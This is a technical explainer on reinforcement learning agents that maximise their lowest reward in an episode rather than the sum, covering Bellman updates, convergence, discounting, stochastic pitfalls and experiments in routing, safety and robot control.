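# What goes wrong when agents maximize their worst reward over time

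## Scoring a sequence by its worst moment

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores that step. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. An episode is one full run of the task, from the starting state to a terminal state or a time limit. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training changes the policy over many episodes toward whatever earns a higher score.

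A recent example comes from knot theory. In *Computations of the slice genus and the unknotting number of links* (2026), each episode starts from a link, which is one or more closed loops that may be knotted or tangled together. The agent tries to turn it into the unlink, where the loops are unknotted and separate. It begins with random moves and gradually learns a policy from positive rewards for good moves and negative rewards for bad ones.

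An episode yields a whole list of rewards, while training needs a single number to push up. Almost always that number is the total. For an episode of T steps with rewards r1, r2, ..., rT, the sum objective is to maximize

r1 + r2 + ... + rT,

often with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, so that the total becomes r1 + γr2 + γ²r3 and so on. Most of the literature defines the goal this way, as Cui and Yu (2023) observe in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*. The minimum objective keeps the same rewards and drops the addition. Its goal is to maximize

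J = min(r1, r2, ..., rT).

J is the lowest single reward of the episode, or its floor. The best policy is the one with the highest floor.

When outcomes are random, both objectives refer to expected values. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) takes the lowest reward in each possible episode and then averages over episodes. Averaging first can give a different result. Suppose an episode has two steps, and each gives a reward of 10 or 0 depending on the toss of a fair coin. The expected reward at either step is 5, but the expected lowest reward is only 2.5, because the lowest reward is 10 only when both steps give 10, which happens one time in four.

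Scoring a sequence by its worst reward changes only the objective, so the environment and the rewards can stay the same. *Planning with General Objective Functions* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that receives −1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and argues that the car's goal is to maximize its lowest reward, not its total. The two goals hardly differ here, since an episode with one crash scores −1 under both. But if the car also earns +1 for every kilometre, a long enough trip makes up for any number of crashes in the total, while a single crash still sets the minimum at −1.

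*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores three paths through a toy environment by several rules, including the sum, mean and maximum of their rewards, and the best path changes with the rule. The choice of rule also affected how trained agents behaved. On Lunar Lander, a standard simulation of a spacecraft landing, the agent trained to maximize its lowest reward descended cautiously and avoided sudden changes of thrust. The agent trained to maximize its highest reward, with a discount, fired its engines aggressively and risked hard landings.

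### Why anyone wants a minimum

A sum of rewards can express many goals, so any argument for replacing it has to rest on particular tasks. Cui and Yu describe the usual tricks. In Go or chess, researchers set every reward before the end to zero, so the total equals the result of the game. In a maze, they subtract a small penalty for each step, so the quickest way out has the highest total. But some quantities that people care about are not totals.

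The speed of a network route is the cleanest case. Chimento and Ishac (2008), in *Defining Network Capacity*, an engineering memo for the Internet, define the capacity of a path as the smallest capacity among its links. A route with links of 100, 100 and 5 megabits per second therefore carries 5, and a route with three links of 50 carries 50, although 205 is a bigger sum than 150. Adding would even favour detours, because every extra link raises the total. The agent in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Routing for Heterogeneous Multi-Hop Wireless Networks* (2025) has the end-to-end rate of its route as its goal, which is the rate of the slowest hop. (Computer scientists call the general search for such a route the widest path problem.)

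Even here, someone has to choose which quantity to take the minimum of. Chimento and Ishac point out that the link with the smallest capacity may not be the bottleneck if it carries little traffic compared with the rest of the path.

Safety is a second reason to score a sequence by its worst moment, because a flight is only as safe as its closest approach to a hazard. Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, build on a line of work that formalizes this idea. Each state s gets a margin q(s), which is positive outside the hazard and zero or negative inside it. The safety value of a policy is the minimum of q over all the states it passes through, so it is positive exactly when the policy never enters the hazard. The average margin can be high even when the policy does enter the hazard, as when an aircraft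 keeps a kilometre of clearance for an hour and then hits a ridge.

In one task, a simulated F-16 must reach a given stretch of airspace and not crash afterwards. Its score is either its highest goal reward at any moment or its lowest safety margin at any moment, whichever is lower.

The sign of the minimum shows whether the aircraft ever hit anything, but not whether a long detour is worth taking to pass 200 metres from the nearest obstacle instead of 100. Under a pure minimum objective, the detour is always worth taking, however long it is.

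The newest application is reasoning. A proof is only as good as its weakest step, and Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, apply this idea to small language models that learn from a larger teacher model. In one of their examples, a model trained only to reach correct final answers calculated a percentage as 4.7619, then used a learned rounding trick to get the right answer, 5. They argue that penalizing the average departure from the teacher does not fix this, because a model can offset one terrible step with a lot of safe boilerplate. If the only rule is that the average penalty over T steps stays below d, the penalty for a single step can be nearly T times d, or almost 100 times the permitted average in a chain of 100 steps.

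Their own remedy limits the running average at every point of the chain, which is looser than a minimum over single steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum itself, with step scores from a process reward model, which scores each step of another model's reasoning.

How well the minimum suits a proof depends on how the steps are scored. If each valid step scores 1 and each invalid step scores 0, the minimum is 1 exactly when the whole proof is valid. With graded scores from a fallible model, a low minimum may mean that a step is invalid, or only that the model scored a valid step too low.

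### Worst moment, worst outcome, worst-off person

In all these cases, "worst" refers to a moment within one episode. Much of the literature on worst cases concerns something else but uses confusingly similar terms.

In decision theory and in robust machine learning, the worst case ranges over possibilities. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, describes the classic version, which compares the worst possible outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The possibilities may also be competing accounts of the agent's goal. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes training a policy against a worst-case reward function in simulated traffic and pandemic control. This function is a set of weights on features of the task, and the weights shift during training as the policy's weaknesses change. In the traffic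 task, the weight on headway, the gap between vehicles, fell close to zero. The method does not single out any moment of the episode. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a "worst-reward" error, which is the error on the worst of several reward models (16 in one experiment), not the lowest reward in an episode.

Planning for the worst conditions and planning for the worst moment can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a drone can take a ridge route or a valley route, and the weather is equally likely to be calm or stormy. The ridge route gives rewards of 9, 1 and 9 in any weather. The valley route gives 6, 6 and 6 in calm weather and 4, 4 and 4 in a storm. A planner that wants the best total in the worst weather takes the ridge, because its total is 19 and the valley's is 12. A planner with the minimum objective takes the valley, because its expected minimum reward is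 5 and the ridge's is 1.

The philosopher John Rawls held that inequalities of resources should benefit the less fortunate. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, formalize this by ranking allocations by maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst part is best. If the drone's three numbers were the incomes of three people, maximin would compare the worst-off person under each option, and it would favour the valley too, in either weather.

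Rawls warned against confusing maximin across persons with maximin across possible outcomes. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he called the equity criterion and the rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and set out to defend the first without relying on the second. He also accepted, as Mandle notes, that the rule for uncertainty is not a suitable guide in general. The two are easy to confuse because Rawls's theory asks which institutions people would choose in an "original position", where nobody knows their own place in society. The worst possible outcome for each person is then to be the worst-off member of that society. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, treats this choice as an ordinary decision under uncertainty.

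Any result that follows from the arithmetic of the minimum alone applies to moments, outcomes and people alike, and economists have long used this. Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, identified the properties that single out lexicographic maximin (maximin with ties broken by the second-worst part, then the third-worst) for a chooser who knows nothing about the probabilities, and then linked the results to choices on behalf of a society. The mathematics is the same whether the parts are possible states of the world, people or time steps.

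One of Maskin's premises is "weak pessimism", which may suit a person who has no idea which one of several possible states will occur. But the moments of an episode all occur, and an agent may know every one of them in advance and still have the minimum objective, so ignorance cannot justify that objective.

Fairness also gives little support for scoring an episode by its worst moment. A common argument for attending to the worst-off person is that one person's gain does not compensate another for a loss. Within an episode, however, the same agent collects all the rewards, and a good hour can often make up for a bad minute. Economists have also applied maximin to generations, which fit neither case neatly because they are different people who also come in order. The case for a minimum over time has to rest on a feature of the task, such as a slow link or a fatal collision that later rewards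 cannot repair.

Moments come in a fixed order, so at any point some rewards are already in the past. The agent's actions also often determine how many moments there will be. Neither complication arises for a planner who faces a given list of possible environments, or for a government dividing income among a given population.

### Four streams of reward

The table gives a small example of how the two objectives differ. Each row lists every reward that one policy would earn, with no randomness and no discounting.

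| Stream | Rewards | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 4, 9, 9, 9 | 31 | 4 |
| C | 5, then the episode ends | 5 | 5 |
| D | 5, 9, 9, 9 | 32 | 5 |

The sum ranks the sequences D, B, A, C from best to worst, with B one point behind D and 26 ahead of C. The minimum ranks B last and ties the other three, so an agent maximizing the minimum would choose C over B and have no reason to pick D over A or C. The mean puts D (8) and B (7.75) well ahead, but it also ties A and C at 5.

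The last column shows three faults. Losing one point at the first step is enough to ruin B's score, C is not penalized for stopping immediately, and D's nines do not raise its score.

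## How an agent learns to maximize a minimum

The number of possible episodes grows exponentially with their length, so an agent usually cannot try them all and keep the best. Most methods learn a value function instead, which gives the score that the agent can expect from each state onward. Under the sum objective, the value of a state follows from the values of the states one step away. If an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, then

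V(s) = max over actions of [r + γV(s′)].

This is the Bellman equation. Training starts from arbitrary guesses for V and repeatedly replaces each guess with the value of the right-hand side. Once the guesses stop changing, the agent takes the action with the highest value in each state.

The same trick works for a minimum, because the lowest number in a list is either the first one or the lowest of the rest. Putting a minimum in place of the addition, and leaving out the discount for now, gives

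V(s) = max over actions of min(r, V(s′)).

The end of an episode also needs a value. This value is 0 when the agent maximizes a sum, because adding 0 changes nothing. Tang and colleagues set it to infinity for a minimum, because min(r, ∞) = r. Leaving it at 0 would give every finished episode a score of 0 or less.

Suppose an agent starts in state A and can go north to B for a reward of 6 or south to C for a reward of 4. From B its only action earns 5 and ends the episode. From C its only action earns 20 and ends the episode. Working backward from the end:

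V(B) = min(5, ∞) = 5

V(C) = min(20, ∞) = 20

V(A) = max(min(6, 5), min(4, 20)) = max(5, 4) = 5

So the agent goes north. Under the sum objective it would go south, because 4 + 20 is more than 6 + 5.

Cui and Yu ran both kinds of update on a small network with ten links, starting from guesses of 0. The minimum update settled after four rounds on a route with link rates of 6, 7, 5 and 5, which carries 5. The sum update took five rounds and settled on a longer route with rates of 6, 7, 8, 4 and 5, which add up to 30, but that route carries only 4.

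### Guesses that never settle

These examples come out cleanly because every route ends. Now give B a second action, waiting, which earns 8 and leaves the agent in B. The equation for B becomes

V(B) = max(5, min(8, V(B))),

and every number from 5 to 8 solves it. The right answer is 8, since an agent that waits forever never receives less. But a first guess of 0 moves to 5 and stays there, and a first guess of 6 stays at 6. Only guesses of 8 or more lead to 8.

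The plain minimum update is not a contraction. An update is a contraction if it always shrinks the gap between two different sets of guesses to at most some fixed fraction of its size, so that repeating it leads to a single answer from any starting point. The ordinary Bellman update with γ below 1 is a contraction because it multiplies every difference between guesses about the future by γ. The minimum update never widens the gap, but it can leave it unchanged. For example, guesses of 6 and 7 for B are still 6 and 7 after any number of rounds.

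*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) gives a more general example, for a system that has to stay out of a hazard. If every state starts with the same estimate, and that estimate is below the lowest possible reward, the update never changes it. Starting each state at its own immediate reward leads to the right values, and an engineer who computes values on a grid from a known model can do this. It helps much less when an agent learns from experience, because its estimates move around during training, and an estimate that drops too low partway through can get stuck just as a bad initial one does.

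The standard repair is the discounted safety equation. It uses a reward g(s) that depends only on the state, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle:

V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min(g(s), max over actions of V(s′)).

If an agent stays forever in a state where g is 8, and γ = 0.9, a first guess of 0 for the state's value becomes 0.8, then 1.52, then 2.17. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 8, which is the equation's only solution.

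In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) credit the equation to Jaime Fisac and colleagues and interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode stops and the score is g(s). Otherwise it continues, and the score is the lower of g(s) and the next state's value.

(Chen and colleagues write the equation with a maximum. They give each state a cost, which is positive when the state is unsafe, and define the value as the highest future cost. Keeping the highest cost low is the same problem as keeping the lowest reward high, with every sign reversed. Maximizing the highest *reward* is a different problem, in which one good moment is enough.)

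When the discount factor γ is below 1, the value no longer equals the worst reward over time. Suppose a vehicle's reward is its safety margin, which is 10 now and will be −1 from the next step on, when it hits an obstacle. With γ = 0.9, the value of its current state is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1. This is positive, so the vehicle counts as safe one step before a crash it cannot avoid. With γ = 0.99, the value is −0.89, which is correctly negative. But γ is also the contraction factor, so at 0.99 a round of updates may remove only 1% of the error. Training therefore usually starts with a lower γ and raises it toward 1.

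### The other discounted minimum

There is a second way to discount a minimum, and the two are easy to mix up. It shrinks the rewards themselves and takes the lowest result:

min(r1, γr2, γ²r3, ...).

Cui and Yu use the matching update, V(s) = max over actions of min(r, γV(s′)). It is also a contraction with factor γ.

When the bad rewards are negative, this discount behaves sensibly, since a later failure lowers the score less. But it also shrinks late positive rewards toward zero, which makes them more likely to be the lowest, so the distant future counts for more than the present. In an endless episode of positive rewards, the score falls toward zero, so an agent in state B would leave for a reward of 5 rather than wait and collect 8 forever.

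Akametalu and colleagues noticed this and proposed subtracting an upper bound L from every reward so that none is positive, then discounting, taking the minimum and adding L back. The table compares the scores of two endless reward streams with γ = 0.9 and L = 10.

| Rule | 10, then −1 forever | 8 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Plain minimum | −1 | 8 |
| Discounted safety equation | 0.1 | 8 |
| Discounted rewards | −0.9 | 0 |
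| Discounted rewards, shifted by L | 0.1 | 8 |

Neither the safety equation nor the shift gets the sign of the first stream right at this γ. Discounting the rewards directly does, because multiplying a number by a positive factor never changes its sign. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) use this approach in continuous time, with a discount that shrinks costs exponentially. They derive a Bellman update whose only solution is exactly this discounted value. They argue that earlier work had either the contraction or the right sign, but not both in one Bellman equation.

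Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the classical method for computing which states can reach a given region. It gives strong guarantees, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the system. When the update was checked against this method, the results agreed closely, including on where the value changes sign.

In endless episodes, though, the value has the right sign but no longer shows the margin. Every state from which the agent can stay safe forever has a value of 0, as in the last column of the table, whether its closest approach to a hazard is one metre or a hundred. That may be acceptable for a safety certificate, but it doesn't much help an agent that is trying to raise its minimum reward. Over a fixed, finite period, the value of a safe state stays positive, although the discount still distorts its size.

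### What the minimum update needs in order to work

Cui and Yu prove their results for a family of objectives by replacing the addition in the Bellman equation with another operation that combines the current reward with the future value. If changing the future value by some amount never changes the operation's result by more than that amount, then with γ below 1 the updates converge to the same values from any starting point. If, in addition, raising the future value never lowers the result, and neither the rewards nor the moves involve chance, then an agent that follows those values is optimal. The minimum meets both conditions on the operation.

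Cui and Yu tested the update on two classic tasks that depend heavily on the discount. In CartPole, an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. They gave a reward of −1 when the pole tilted more than 12 degrees and 0 otherwise. Without a discount, every episode with a fall would have a minimum of −1, however long the pole had stayed up. With their γ of 0.95, a fall at the tenth step scores −0.63 and a fall at the fiftieth scores −0.08, so the agent learns to keep the pole up longer. Over six training runs, it learned about as quickly as an agent given the usual reward for each step the pole stayed upright.

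In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the agent received −1 for each missed ball. It learned slightly more slowly than the ordinary agent and scored slightly lower over three runs. Cui and Yu attribute this to the agent's only goal, keeping the ball in play, which gives it no reason to aim for the bricks. They measured performance in both games by the conventional total score, so these tests show that the minimum can replace a sum in such games, but not that it does better.

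Their wireless experiment is a stronger test because the minimum is the real goal. Three data flows had to cross a square kilometre of randomly placed radio nodes, using eight frequency bands. Each flow had one agent, which built the route hop by hop and saw only its ten nearest neighbours. Cui and Yu trained each method on 380,000 random layouts and tested it on 1,000 new ones.

| Method | Links per flow | Average rate of the slowest link |
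|---|---|---|
| Minimum update | 13.0 | 1.76 Mbps |
| Learning from finished routes | 13.8 | 1.42 Mbps |
| Sum update | 31.2 | 0.21 Mbps |

The sum update did badly mostly because adding up rates favours detours, so it chose long chains of short hops that interfered with one another. The method in the middle row is a fairer comparison because it also aims for the highest bottleneck rate. It waits until a route is complete and learns from the rate that route achieved, so one terrible random hop during exploration lowers the estimate for every earlier choice on the route. The minimum update learns from its current estimate of the best continuation, so a bad exploratory hop later on affects it less. It reached a rate 24% higher than the middle row's method and converged much faster.

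The proofs do not cover this experiment. Cui and Yu set γ to 1 in both routing tests, which removes the guarantee of contraction. This does no harm in the ten-link network, because no route there can loop back on itself. In the wireless task, they acknowledge that the agents are also not guaranteed to find the best routes because they see only part of the network.

Wang and colleagues describe a way to plan for a minimum without assigning values to minimums. Their method maximizes the k-th largest reward in deterministic tasks with a fixed number of steps, H. The lowest reward is the case where k equals H. The planner rounds the rewards to a grid, tries each grid value as a candidate minimum and computes the most rewards of at least that size that an episode can contain. This count is an ordinary sum, so the usual Bellman equation handles it. The best minimum is the highest candidate that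 all H rewards can meet. In the first example above, both rewards can be at least 5 (north gives 6 and 5), but no route has two rewards of 6 or more, so the answer is again 5. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps, and to the fineness of the grid.

Their general algorithm for this kind of planning requires the objective to meet three conditions. It must not depend on the order of the rewards, it must barely change when the rewards change by a small proportion, and it must barely change when tiny rewards are replaced with 0. The minimum of rewards between 0 and 1 meets all three. They prove that if any one of these conditions fails, planning can take time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The first condition excludes both discounted minimums, since a discount makes order matter.

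### Why chance breaks the equation

The proofs by Cui and Yu and by Wang and colleagues assume a world without chance. This assumption matters because the minimum equation averages the future before taking the minimum, which can give the wrong answer, as the two coin tosses earlier showed. Suppose an agent receives 5 and then, on a fair coin toss, either 10 or 0. The second step has an average value of 5, so the equation gives min(5, 5) = 5 for the whole episode, but the expected floor is 2.5.

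The error is always an overestimate, because averaging the future first lets good outcomes cancel bad ones. A good outcome cannot actually raise the floor above the lowest reward already received, while a bad outcome can lower it. The minimum of the averages is therefore never lower than the average of the minimums, and it is often higher. This can lead the agent to choose the worse option. If the alternative to the coin toss is a certain 4 at both steps, the equation assigns 5 to the coin toss and 4 to the alternative, although the coin toss has an expected floor of only 2.5.

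The mistake is easy to make in a derivation. *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning* (Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues, 2020) sets out to maximize the expected highest reward of an episode, but one step of its derivation moves the expectation inside the maximum. For the same coin toss, the resulting equation gives max(5, 5) = 5, which undervalues the gamble because the expected highest reward is 7.5. The paper's first test, a grid of gold mines, could not have exposed the error because the agent's moves had deterministic results.

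Interpreting γ as the chance of continuing has the same weakness. The discounted safety equation does not give exactly the expected floor of an episode that may stop at any time. Suppose the margins are 5, 9 and 1, and the episode has an even chance of stopping after the first step and again after the second. Its floor is 5 if it stops at either point and 1 if it goes on, so the expected floor is 4. With γ = 0.5, the equation gives 5 for the second state, halfway between 9 and 1, and therefore 5 for the first state too. The gap between the two results closes as γ approaches 1.

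### Turning the minimum back into a sum

Nägele and colleagues solve the problem of chance by changing the rewards instead of the equation. Their method keeps track of the running minimum, h, which is the lowest reward so far. The agent receives its first reward in full. At every later step, if the task gives reward r, the agent receives

min(0, r − h)

instead, and h then becomes the lower of h and r. The agent pays only when a reward sets a new low, and the payment is the amount by which the floor drops.

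For an episode with rewards 7, 9, 4, 6 and 2, the converted rewards are 7, 0, −3, 0 and −2. They add up to 2, the lowest of the original five. The converted rewards add up to the lowest original reward in every episode, so their expected total equals the expected floor for any policy, however random the environment. In the coin example, the agent receives 5 and then either 0 or −5, so the expected total is 2.5, which equals the expected floor.

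The conversion also adds h to the state that the agent observes. Without it, the converted rewards would look erratic, since a reward of 3 becomes 0 when h is 2 and −4 when h is 7. The agent may also need h to choose well, and Nägele and colleagues give a two-step example in which an update without h picks the wrong policy. With h in the state, the task is an ordinary one with a sum objective, so any standard algorithm can solve it and the existing convergence proofs still apply.

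One drawback is that most of the converted rewards are zero. Nägele and colleagues used a related objective, the lowest cost found at any point in a search, and their agent also received zero reward at almost every step. In episodes of many hundreds of steps, it learned slowly at first.

They compared the conversion with Cui and Yu's update on small deterministic grids, the kind of task that update suits. Each tile had a random reward between −1 and 1, and the agent moved forward at every step until it had crossed the grid. Over 30 grids with five training runs each, the conversion achieved a somewhat higher minimum reward on average and trained equally fast. The two methods made similar errors in predicting values, so the difference may come from how much a small error harms each method. The conversion's main advantage is in tasks with random outcomes, where Cui and Yu's guarantee of an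 optimal policy does not apply.

The same idea was used to train an agent to land a lunar lander in random wind, with a penalty for its highest speed added to the usual rewards. The agent was penalized only when it exceeded its previous top speed. Its trade-off between speed and landing score was consistently better than that of an agent penalized for its squared speed at every step.

### One equation for many objectives

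Tang and colleagues went back to changing the equation, so neither the rewards nor the states have to change. Their framework defines an objective by the starting values of one or more statistics, a rule for updating them with each reward, and a formula that turns them into a score. The updates run backward from the end of the episode. The minimum needs one statistic, which starts at infinity. The mean needs two, the number of rewards and their sum. The range needs the highest and the lowest reward. Each objective defined this way has a Bellman equation.

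Their condition for a unique solution is again contraction, meaning the update has to shrink differences between statistics by a fixed factor below 1. The plain minimum doesn't meet this condition, for the reason state B illustrates. They still used it without a discount in their robot simulations, so the guarantee doesn't cover the update that produced the cautious landings described earlier.

Randomness also complicates their framework. The correct version learns the whole distribution of future minimums and averages only at the end, which avoids the error in the coin example. They note that even for ordinary sums, learning distributions can converge less reliably than learning averages, and they leave a full study to later work.

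In one experiment, Tang and colleagues compared their method with the conversion of Nägele and colleagues, but the task was not to maximize a minimum. The agents managed an investment portfolio and aimed for a high Sharpe ratio, which is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains. On test data over five runs, Tang and colleagues' method averaged 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.92, and the conversion averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.79. These ranges overlap heavily, so the result is weak evidence about which method would learn a minimum better.

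Chen and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the discounted safety equation and improve it. Each update carries information about a distant hazard back only one step. The discount factor γ also forces a trade-off between stability and accuracy, because training is stable only when γ is below 1, but the value is accurate only as γ approaches 1.

The method looks ahead a random number of steps, n, and records the worst cost over those steps. It usually uses that cost alone, but with probability δⁿ, where δ is a number below 1, it also includes its current estimate of the value of the state where it stopped. A second number, λ, sets the average number of steps to 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 for the λ of 0.99 used in the main tests. Stability and accuracy no longer depend on the same number, because any δ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and raising λ toward 1 brings the value closer to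 the true worst cost.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom, on flat ground, on rough ground and among moving obstacles. They compared it mainly with the discounted safety equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. Their measures included how early the value predicted a fall or collision, as a share of the time from the start of the episode to the accident, and the error in the predicted margin. They report that the method separated safe from unsafe states better than one-step updates and estimated the margins more accurately, both in simulation and on the physical robot.

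Those tests judged only predictions, since the method learns the worst future cost of an existing policy and does not search for a better one. The answers counted as correct were also partly guesses, because the researchers assumed that a robot that was safe at the end of a recording would stay safe.

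## Why ending early pays

When these methods work, they find the policy with the highest minimum reward. In many tasks, that policy ends the episode as soon as possible.

Suppose the minimum reward in an episode so far is m. If one more step brings a reward r, the minimum becomes min(m, r), which is lower than m if r is less than m and equal to m otherwise. Any number of extra steps can therefore lower the minimum but never raise it, so an episode never has a higher minimum than the same episode ended earlier.

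Suppose the agent can end the episode after any step, with no reward or penalty for stopping. Changing any policy so that the agent stops after its first reward either raises the floor of each possible episode or leaves it the same. The same is true of the expected floor, however random the environment is. One best policy is therefore to take the action with the highest expected first reward and then stop. In the earlier example, where going north gave 6 and then 5, an agent that could stop at B would finish with a floor of 6.

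This result applies only when comparing an episode with its own beginning. A short episode can still score lower than a different, longer one. For example, an episode with a single reward of 3 scores lower than one with four rewards of 5.

The Bellman equation leads to the same policy. Tang and colleagues set the value of a finished episode to infinity, so a step that earns r is worth exactly r if it ends the episode and at most r if it doesn't. This convention fails if the agent can stop before its first reward, because an empty episode would then have an infinite score. A designer has to prevent the agent from stopping that early or give the empty episode a finite score.

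The running-minimum conversion of Nägele and colleagues also shows why ending early helps. It rewrites the lowest reward as an ordinary sum in which every term after the first is zero or negative. In the earlier example with rewards of 7, 9, 4, 6 and 2, the running total goes 7, 7, 4, 4, 2, so an agent that stops after the first or second step keeps all 7 points. When the agent maximizes its highest reward instead of its lowest, no later term is negative, so extra steps can never lower the total.

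The second step in that example didn't lower the minimum, so stopping after one step and stopping after two score the same. Ties like this are common when the objective is a minimum. But any chance that the next reward will be a new low makes stopping the better choice.

### How much an extra step costs

Suppose an agent receives T rewards, each drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The chance that one reward is above x is 1 − x, so the chance that all T are above x is (1 − x)^T. The expected minimum is the area under that curve from 0 to 1, which is 1/(T + 1).

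| Steps | Expected sum | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.01 |

The agent's behaviour has no effect on these rewards, and each step is as good as any other. Yet the expected minimum falls by more than 80% between the first step and the tenth.

The loss is largest at the start. A second step lowers the expected minimum by about 0.17, while an eleventh lowers it by less than 0.01. The loss also depends on how much the rewards vary. If they ranged from 4 to 5, the expected minimum would start at 4.5 and never drop below 4. If they were all equal, it would not drop at all.

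### Why a survival bonus does not help

Agents that maximize the sum of their rewards can have a similar problem. If every step gives a reward of −1 and the agent may leave at any time, it leaves at once, since ten steps would total −10. The usual fix is to add a constant bonus for each step the agent survives. With a bonus of 2, each step gives +1 and ten steps total +10, so the agent stays.

Under a minimum, the bonus cancels out. Adding b to every reward gives

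min(r1 + b, ..., rT + b) = min(r1, ..., rT) + b,

and the length of the episode does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose the first reward is −1 and the second would be −3. Stopping after one step gives a floor of −1, and going on gives −3. With a bonus of 2 the floors are 1 and −1, so stopping is still better by 2 points. A bonus of 1,000 would leave the same gap.

No change to the step rewards can make continuing strictly better than ending if ending carries no penalty, because the proof holds for any step rewards. A bonus that grows with time can keep later rewards from falling below the earlier minimum, but continuing then only ties with ending.

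A survival bonus can matter only if the agent does not receive it on the step where it fails. That step then has a lower reward than the others and may determine the minimum, in which case withholding the bonus acts as a penalty for failing.

### An extra push from discounting

The discounted minimum min(r1, γr2, γ²r3, ...) gives the agent another reason to stop early when rewards are positive. With a constant reward of 5 and γ = 0.99, an episode of one step scores 5, ten steps score about 4.57 and 100 steps score about 1.85, even though the reward never drops. To keep the score at 5, the hundredth reward would have to be about 13.5.

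The effect is different when rewards are negative. An episode with a constant reward of −5 scores −5 at any length. If the only bad reward comes from failing at the end, discounting gives longer episodes higher scores, as it did in CartPole.

The discounted safety equation does not add this incentive to end early, but it never makes continuing score higher than stopping either. A state's value is a weighted average of g(s) and something no greater than g(s), so it never exceeds g(s), the score for stopping there.

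### What the agents did in experiments

Tang and colleagues trained agents with a minimum objective in five environments, which differ in how an episode can end.

The simplest environment is a grid of 3 by 4 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom right. Each step gives a small negative reward that depends on the square, and reaching the goal gives a positive one. The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, and trained for 10,000 steps with a sum, maximum, minimum or mean objective. Three runs with different random seeds all reached the same solution. The agent with the maximum objective ignored the negative rewards along the way and favoured shorter paths, while the minimum objective encouraged what Tang and colleagues call risk-averse behaviour.

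Another objective tested on the grid was the highest reward minus λ times the range of the rewards. This equals λ times the lowest reward plus (1 − λ) times the highest, so raising λ from 0 to 1 gradually shifts the agent's objective from the highest reward to the lowest.

In the second environment, an agent crosses a flat area to a fixed goal while wind pushes it around, and rewards are higher near the centre. Tang and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 time steps across 64 parallel copies of the environment, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy directly in small steps. The agent trained to maximize its highest reward sought out high-reward paths, while the agent trained to maximize its lowest reward behaved more conservatively and consistently. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that, because PPO's policy chooses actions partly at random, their version optimizes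 the minimum of the expected rewards rather than the expected minimum, but they argue that this is still a meaningful goal.

Neither of these tasks shows an agent quitting early. The other three are physics simulations in which an agent can fail partway through. In Lunar Lander, the agent has continuous control of the lander's engines. Hopper is a one-legged robot with three joints that moves in two dimensions, and Ant is a four-legged robot with eight joints. Both robots are supposed to move forward. The agents used TD3, an algorithm for continuous control that trains two value estimates and uses the lower one. The sum and maximum had a discount of 0.99, and the minimum had none.

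Tang and colleagues ran each of five objectives with four seeds. They present average scores on radar charts, show sample trajectories, and describe the behaviour as follows.

| Objective | Lunar Lander | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Smooth, balanced landing | Strong on most measures | Stable, efficient movement |
| Maximum | Aggressive thrust, risk of hard landings | Lost its balance quickly | Moved too fast and rolled over |
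| Minimum | Careful descent | Stopped using its joints and fell | Stayed low, collapsed and ended early |
| Sum plus maximum | Slightly more aggressive than the sum | High peak rewards, occasional falls | Fast and unstable |
| Sum minus variance | Stayed in the air until the episode ended | Controlled, slightly lower rewards | Steady, with longer episodes |

The same objective, trained with the same algorithm, produced a careful lander and two robots that fell over.

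### How each task scores a failure

The software library Gymnasium includes all three simulations, and its documentation gives their default rewards. The Farama Foundation's documentation page *Hopper* defines the reward for each step as 1 point for being healthy, plus the forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty for using the joints. The robot stops being healthy, and the episode ends, when its torso drops below 0.7 metres or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). Otherwise the episode lasts 1,000 steps.

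The Hopper gets 1 point for each step it stays healthy, which is a survival bonus of the kind described above, and there is no separate penalty for falling. When rewards are summed, the bonus adds 1,000 points if the robot stays up for the whole episode. When only the minimum reward counts, the bonus raises that minimum by 1 point whether the robot lasts 10 steps or 1,000.

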